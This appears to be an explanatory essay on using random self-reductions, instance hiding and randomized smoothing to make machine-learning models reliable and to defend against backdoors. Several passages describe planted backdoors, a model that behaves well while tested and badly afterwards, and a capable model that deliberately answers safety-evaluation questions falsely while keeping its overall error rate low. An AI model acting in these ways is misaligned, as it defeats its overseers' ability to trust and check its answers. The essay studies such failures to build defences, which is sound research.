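Suppose x is a patient's medical record and f(x) is the correct diagnosis. A random self-reduction would replace the record with a few random records, none of which alone carries any information about the patient. The model would diagnose each one, and a simple formula would combine the results into the correct diagnosis for the patient. Nobody knows such a formula, and there is little reason to expect one. Linear functions have one because adding r to any input changes the output by the same amount. But a cough suggests different diagnoses in a 70-year-old smoker and a 3-year-old child, so no fixed rule describes how adding a cough to a record changes the diagnosis.

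A record may also fit two illnesses equally well, in which case f isn't a function of the record. This problem is less serious, because Goldwasser and colleagues' mitigators still work when some labels break the rule, as long as a rule of the right kind fits nearly all the labels.

The correct answer to a legal question is harder to define, because two courts can decide the same facts differently, and competent lawyers may disagree before either rules. We could fix the court and the date and let f(x) be what that court would decide. A self-reduction would then have to derive the outcome of one dispute from the outcomes of random, unrelated ones. Lawyers argue from cases that resemble the one at hand, but uniformly random queries can't favour such cases.

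Random queries also have to be drawn from some distribution. Erata and colleagues define self-reductions for uniformly distributed inputs and treat learning them under other distributions as out of scope. But uniformly random values for age, weight and blood pressure would rarely describe a plausible patient. The queries would have to resemble data from real patients without revealing anything about the patient in question.

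Some steps within these tasks do have self-reductions. For example, a risk score that adds points for age, blood pressure and smoking is a linear function of those values. But a few lines of code can compute the score exactly, so nobody needs to correct a model's attempt at it.

### Accuracy on the corrector's queries

Suppose a network has learned addition from sums that people write, nearly all of them with numbers of at most six digits, and is right on 99.9% of such sums. To correct its answer to x + y, we work modulo 2⁶⁴, pick uniformly random 64-bit numbers r and s, and compute

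P(x + r, y + s) − P(r, s).

About 95% of the numbers in these queries have 19 or 20 digits, and only one in 18 trillion has six digits or fewer. If the network gets 2% of random 64-bit sums right, both answers in a round are right at most 2% of the time, though the network would almost certainly have answered 37 + 58 correctly if asked directly.

Voting gives no guarantee at this error rate. If the rounds produce widely scattered answers, the user at least has a warning. But if the network ignores the second number whenever the numbers are long and returns the first, every round gives (37 + r) − r = 37, and the vote is unanimous for a wrong answer.

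A short test would reveal the problem. We draw random pairs of 64-bit numbers, add them on an ordinary computer, and compare the sums with the network's answers. The network in the example would probably fail on the first pair. Eleven right answers in a row show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 25%, the limit for correcting linear functions by majority vote. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 in a row. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or the length of the inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues estimate that, in general, checking whether the error rate is below ε takes about 1/ε² labelled examples.

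The mismatch is also easy to repair for arithmetic. A trainer can generate random 64-bit sums with correct answers using almost no compute. Alternatively, the corrector can use a smaller modulus. If x and y are both below a million, modulo 2,000,000 is enough, and the queries have at most seven digits. They still differ from the small, round numbers that people favour, so the model's accuracy on them has to be measured again.

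For diagnosis, the same test would need doctors to label the examples. If the queries were uniformly random records, doctors couldn't label them, because a record that describes no possible patient has no correct diagnosis.

### The corrector's own steps

The addition example is artificial because a corrector that can compute x + r can also compute x + y without the network. Multiplication is a more sensible example because the corrector only has to add.

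With a language model, something also has to turn a written question into an input, send the queries, read the replies and combine them. Ordinary code can do most of this reliably. Interpreting the question is harder, and it happens before any randomisation, so a mistake there affects every round. If the question is about a dozen boxes of 144 pencils and the software reads "a dozen" as 10, the corrector will return 1,440 with near certainty instead of 1,728. If another language model interprets the question, the system is only as reliable as that model is on that particular question.

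The random numbers must also come from a trustworthy source. If the suspect model chose r, it could choose values that lead to inputs on which it is wrong. Training has a similar weakness. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a company could prove it ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and still plant a backdoor, unless someone also certifies its random numbers.

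### A fixed function

The proofs treat the model as a fixed function, but hosted language models don't behave exactly like one. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the same prompt can produce different outputs even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the main cause is that servers process requests in batches of varying size. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit on an ordinary computer. Some software now gives the same result for every batch size.

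This variation does not by itself invalidate the union bound, which requires only a limit on how often the model is wrong on a random query, including errors caused by the hardware.

The guarantee fails when an answer can depend on the other queries. A model that receives x + r and r in the same conversation can compute x and give wrong answers only for that x. *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1989) treats programs that adapt to earlier queries as a separate problem.

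Separate conversations prevent this only if the model has no memory across them and the service's operator is honest. An operator watching for a particular x can check whether any two queries it has received differ by x. Mixing the queries with other traffic offers little protection, because among a million unrelated random 64-bit numbers, the chance that any two differ by x is about one in 18 million. A match therefore almost certainly identifies the pair.

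A better remedy is to send the two queries to separate copies of the model that can't communicate with each other. If r is chosen afresh in every round, each copy receives only independent, uniformly random numbers, however many rounds there are. A single copy is enough when the self-reduction makes only one query, as for the discrete logarithm.

A copy with memory could still behave well while someone tests its accuracy and badly afterwards. The user can detect this by continuing to test, mixing random inputs whose answers are known into the corrector's queries. Since both kinds of query have the same distribution, a copy that starts giving many wrong answers will soon get a test question wrong.

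Reusing random numbers to save work also makes the queries dependent on each other. Erata and colleagues suggest that a weak device could compute the sigmoid function at one random r in advance, store the result, and then make only one call per new input. This doesn't suit a self-corrector, because every round for a given x would repeat the same two queries and voting would achieve nothing. A wrong stored value could also spoil the answers for every input.

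### Hiding the question from the model

Keeping x from the model was originally a goal in its own right. Martín Abadi, Joan Feigenbaum and Joe Kilian studied it in 1987 as a form of computing with encrypted data, and later work calls it instance hiding. In *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*, one party knows x but lacks the power to compute f(x). It wants to get f(x) from a second party, which can compute f and will answer any query, while revealing no more about x than it must.

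A self-reduction with one query automatically hides the input x from the stronger party that answers the query. For yes-or-no questions, *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) describes reductions that turn every "yes" input into a random "yes" input of the same length, and every "no" input into a random "no" input. The stronger party then learns only the length of x and the answer. Goldwasser and Micali's method of deciding whether a number is a square works this way.

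Hiding the input also improves reliability, because a model can't fail selectively on inputs it can't recognise. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from a company called Eve. The detector is 90% accurate, but it clears every return filed by people on Eve's secret list. If the authority had a self-reduction for tax fraud, the detector would receive only random returns and couldn't check them against the list. Eve could still control how often the detector is wrong, which the authority can measure, but couldn't choose whose returns it wrongly clears.

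Hiding doesn't replace accuracy. A model that gives wrong answers to everything learns nothing about x and is still useless.

Not every function can have this protection. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) summarises the main result of Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian: if f is NP-hard, no efficient user can get f(x) from a single oracle while hiding everything except the length of x, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The paper also has positive results for several oracles, including oracles that agree on a strategy before the protocol starts. Copies of one model fit this case, because sharing all their weights is in effect a prior agreement.

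### Queries near the input

Randomised smoothing, a widely used defence for image classifiers, also queries a model at random inputs and takes a vote, but its queries stay close to the original image. It protects against adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make the model misclassify them. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the method runs the model on many copies of the image, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every value, and returns the most common class.

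Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, and suppose p is above one half. Then the method returns the same class for every image within a distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If image values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to change a single value from 0 to 1, or a thousand values by about 3% each.

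To see why this works, suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance D. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among all models that give the top class to a share p of the original cloud, the share falls most for a model that separates the classes by a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. It then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This stays above one half as long as D is less than R. The proof assumes nothing about the model, and no larger R would be valid for every model with the same p.

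The theorem guarantees that the answer stays the same near x, but not that it is right. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images on which the method is right and its answer provably can't change within a given distance. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) gives recent figures for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table compares these with the 2019 results from Cohen and colleagues.

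| Method | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, best noise level for each distance | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| With denoising, σ = 0.5 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| With denoising, σ = 1 | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| With denoising, σ chosen for each image | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

The newer methods use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove most of the noise before classification. The 0% occurs because R can be at most 1.6 when σ = 0.5. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same class, we can conclude only that p is at least 99.93%, at the 0.1% failure rate used here. In the 2025 paper, a second smoothed model chooses σ for each image. This avoids the cut-off at 1.6, but a fixed σ of 0.5 still does slightly better at the shorter distances.

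*LipNeXt* (2026) objects that a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more runs of the model. This seems overstated, because for an image whose noisy copies all agree, tripling the number of copies reduces the chance from one in a thousand to one in a billion without reducing the certified distance. Its other objection, that smoothing already needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, is more serious. Sun and colleagues report that certifying one small image on a high-end graphics card takes 14 seconds with ordinary smoothing and 23 seconds with their method.

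Smoothing offers no protection against an attacker who builds the model and targets a particular image x*. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that the attacker can make the model return a chosen class for anything that looks like x* plus noise. Such inputs almost never occur in a test set, so measured accuracy doesn't change. Every noisy copy of x* gets the false class, so smoothing certifies that class out to the largest possible distance. A self-corrector's queries are spread over all inputs, so an attacker would have to corrupt the model's answers on a large, measurable share of inputs to have the same effect.

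The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues nevertheless proposes smoothing as a defence against backdoors. They prove that a smoothed model gives similar outputs for nearby inputs whatever the attacker did, and that it stays about as accurate on average if the ground truth is also smooth. Both results still hold when an attacker corrupts a whole neighbourhood, because the wrong answer at x* agrees with the answers around it and barely affects average accuracy. Smoothing can help against triggers that are small changes to an input, if the model is right on most of the nearby inputs. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* left testing this on a working backdoor to future work.

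### A model that chooses where it fails

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, wants to prove that certain training methods produce honest models. Such proofs would usually guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε, and learning theory treats the failures as randomly distributed. The team worries that a sufficiently capable model could control where the failures fall, even if no outside attacker planted them.

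Suppose a model answers a million questions a day with an error rate of at most 0.1%, and 100 of the questions are about whether a new system is safe to use. If errors occur at random at that rate, there is about a 90% chance that all 100 answers are right. But a model that recognises those questions could answer every one of them falsely and still have an overall error rate of only 0.01%, a tenth of the limit. Instance hiding would prevent this, but it requires a self-reduction, and nobody has one for questions about safety.

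AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research questions, looks for other ways to get such guarantees. Many of the questions concern debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim so that a weaker judge can decide. In one version, a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator assigns each one a probability. The method relies on several independent pieces of evidence, so that one mistake doesn't overturn the conclusion. AISI notes that error-correction theorems in other fields show how to make an unstable computation stable, and asks whether similar theorems are possible for arguments in natural language.

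The main difficulty is getting independent evidence. If each of 11 pieces of evidence is independently correct 80% of the time, the majority is wrong about 1.2% of the time. If all 11 derive from the same source, the majority is wrong 20% of the time. A self-corrector's user creates independence by drawing a fresh r in each round. Nobody knows how to do this for arguments about medicine or engineering, and language models often repeat an error across samples and rephrasings.

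AISI asks how to tell in practice whether pieces of evidence are independent, what kind of independence the proofs need, and for which topics it holds. Using human judges doesn't ensure independence, because their biases are correlated across people and over time. AISI also asks whether a debate could prevent a model from steering towards questions that people tend to get wrong.

One proposed approach is to assume that people are wrong on some unknown share ε of questions, and to report uncertainty whenever errors on that share could reverse the result. If a conclusion rests on 1,000 human judgments and ε is 1%, it should stand only if no change to ten of those judgments would reverse it. This test doesn't depend on which judgments are wrong, but a long chain of reasoning in which every step is essential would never pass it.

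AISI considers it a central problem in backdoor defence to find a natural class of functions that a defender can protect efficiently but nobody can learn efficiently. The problem comes from work by Christiano and colleagues, whose most general defences depend on learning. AISI also asks whether backdoors would be easier to detect if researchers understood a model as a small circuit that calls on parts they can't yet interpret. Most encryption needs large circuits, so the cryptographic arguments that backdoors are undetectable might no longer apply.

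### Hopeful and sceptical readings

Goldwasser and colleagues describe their 2024 results as preliminary evidence that random self-reducibility could help remove backdoors from real models. If the facts a model should predict have a suitable structure, the defence works against every backdoor that leaves the model accurate enough, including kinds nobody has thought of yet.

"Turning Average-Case Accuracy into Worst-Case Reliability by Self-Correction" suggests looking for other structures that are common in real data and using the model's weights instead of treating the model as a black box. It may also be possible to test for a structure directly. Under certain assumptions, a small sample can show whether labels are close to a linear function. For some other structures, high accuracy after mitigation might be evidence that the structure is there.

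A sceptic can reply that the accuracy condition is easy to check, but most uses are ruled out because they have no known self-reduction. People can already write exact programs for most functions with known self-reductions. For example, Bitween's 80 test functions all have formulas. Where no fast exact program exists, as for the permanent modulo a large prime, the self-reduction implies that a fast model accurate on random inputs probably doesn't exist either. That leaves a fairly narrow set of uses, such as protecting exact programs from hardware faults, or correcting a model that runs much faster than the user's best exact program.

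The sceptical reading fits present language models better. No theorem rules out a self-reduction for some part of diagnosis or law, but nobody has proposed one. The hopeful reading would be much stronger if someone found a self-reduction for a function that people can learn only from data, and showed that a trained network is accurate on the queries the self-reduction makes.
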